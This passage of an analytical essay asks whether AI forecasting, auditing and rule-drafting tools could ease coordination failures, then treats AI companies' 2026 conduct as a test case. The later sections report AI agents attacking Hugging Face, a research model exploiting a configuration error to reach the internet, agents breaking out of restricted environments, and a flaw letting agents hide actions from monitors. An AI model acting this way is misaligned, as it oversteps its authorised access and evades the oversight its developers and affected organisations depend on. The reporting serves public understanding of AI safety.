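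In the prisoner's dilemma, where pushing ahead alone is worth 4, the forecast has to change the payoffs too. Suppose it shows that pushing ahead brings a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Pushing ahead alone is then worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and pushing ahead together is worth 0.7. The countries are now in a coordination game, but each will hold back only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the other will too, so they need a good deal of trust in each other as well as belief in the forecast.

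The threshold experiments support this route only when people learn fairly precisely where the danger begins. A forecast that puts the risk from a new technology somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent may not change anyone's choice.

### Exposing what people do

Some tools would provide information about people's conduct. Forethought's sketches include a system that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and reports contradictions without publishing the records. Forethought says such a system might prevent cases like that of the British Post Office, which brought hundreds of wrongful prosecutions because of its faulty Horizon computer system. A similar check on Exxon could have found that the company's public doubts about climate models didn't match its own scientists' projections.

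Supran and colleagues did that work decades late, using documents that had already become public. An AI system could do it much sooner if a law gave it access to institutions' records. Forethought expects institutions to resist such laws and warns that a dishonest institution could tamper with the records it hands over.

Exposure also has to lead to a penalty, which Gujarat's regulator could impose on factories but patients couldn't impose on bad clinics.

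### Designing better rules

New rules often fail in ways their drafters didn't expect, as Montana's clean-up law for mines did. The sketches propose an AI system that reads a draft law, treaty or company charter, predicts how people will exploit it, and suggests safer wording. Such a system might well have predicted that mining companies could avoid the clean-up by declaring bankruptcy.

Deutsch's view that institutions are a kind of knowledge is most useful here. Groups in the laboratory did best when they agreed on their own system of fines, so a tool that helps people find such arrangements could be very useful.

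People still have to adopt the rules. Negotiators over the Pandemic Agreement already have many proposals for sharing vaccines, but they disagree because each proposal favours some countries over others. An AI system might find a compromise they have missed, but it couldn't make governments want to sign it. The system would also help anyone looking for loopholes, which is why Forethought wants everyone to have access to it.

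### How the tools could backfire

Tools that reveal a rival's progress can make a close race more dangerous, as some of the race models predict.

AI tools that explain evidence can also be used to raise doubts about it. Finnveden wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and cites an early test in which it was. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But when Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and a company that only needs to raise doubts can use those methods anyway.

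Other users will ignore good advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses didn't improve, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. While they had no obvious reason to avoid the truth, a minister whose career depends on the answer has more reason to ignore a forecast, and a forecast has no value to someone who would act the same way regardless.

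### AI companies as a test

AI development is a test of these explanations, because the people who run the leading companies have described the danger in public. If ignorance is the main problem, we would expect them to slow down once they accept that the danger is serious. If incentives are the problem, we would expect them to carry on while asking for rules that also bind their rivals. If incentives produce the ignorance, we would expect them to avoid tests that might bring bad news. If complex organisations are the problem, we would expect their safeguards to fail even when everyone wants them to work.

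For much of 2026, the AI companies behaved as the incentives explanation predicts. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Quartz took the essay to mean that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

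In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to make a controlled slowdown possible. The statement said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

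In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a coordinated slowdown in which outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would seek a global arrangement. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Eleven weeks later they had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) had described this kind of failure, in which people don't act together "even when everyone agrees on the problem".

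The agreement was only partial, though. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking rules that large companies could afford and start-ups couldn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has argued for a commanding lead over China by 2028, to avoid a neck-and-neck race. So Amodei can keep building AI without acting against his stated beliefs. Critics dispute those beliefs. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't. Better evidence about whether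 Anthropic can build AI safely might therefore still change what the company does.

Even companies that want to slow down together face legal obstacles. Amodei has asked for limited exemptions from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A global agreement would also need technology to detect cheating, and Forethought thinks the AI auditors that might do this confidentially would be hard to build.

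### Why OpenAI paused

Competition alone doesn't explain what OpenAI did that summer and autumn. In July a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

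People learned new facts from these events. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that nobody had known about, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Amodei says that in 2023 he thought a pause would achieve little, because researchers could learn little from such weak models about controlling stronger ones. He says the Hugging Face attack and the growing speed of AI progress convinced him that companies now needed more time.

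But the incidents also made it more expensive to carry on as before. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Suppose two weeks of repairs cost a company 20, and an escape would cost it 200 and everyone else 2,000. If the company thinks the repairs would lower the chance of an escape by 5 percentage points, it expects them to save it only 10, so it keeps training, even though the repairs are worth 110 to the world as a whole. After an incident, it may decide that the repairs would lower the chance by 20 points. Or it may keep its old estimate but expect angry customers and regulators to raise its own loss from 200 to 800. Either change makes the repairs worth 40 to the company, so it pauses, and outsiders can't tell from the pause which estimate changed.

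A company slowing down without an incident of its own is stronger evidence. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That suggests facts from one company's accident can influence another company. However, Anthropic had disclosed less severe incidents earlier in the year, so it isn't a clear example of a company without incidents of its own.

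The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A fuller Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. It also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown suits the companies financially, because each new model costs so much more than the last. Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

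Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might escape human control, but OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had broken out. Donors to Somalia also acted sooner after they had seen a famine. A forecasting tool would have to persuade people before the disaster, which is much harder. Safety tests may come closer to doing this, because they can produce a small failure on purpose. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of such tests, but two real incidents had just given it more reason than usual to take the results seriously.

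Outside evaluators are supposed to make such results harder to ignore. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. Zvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.
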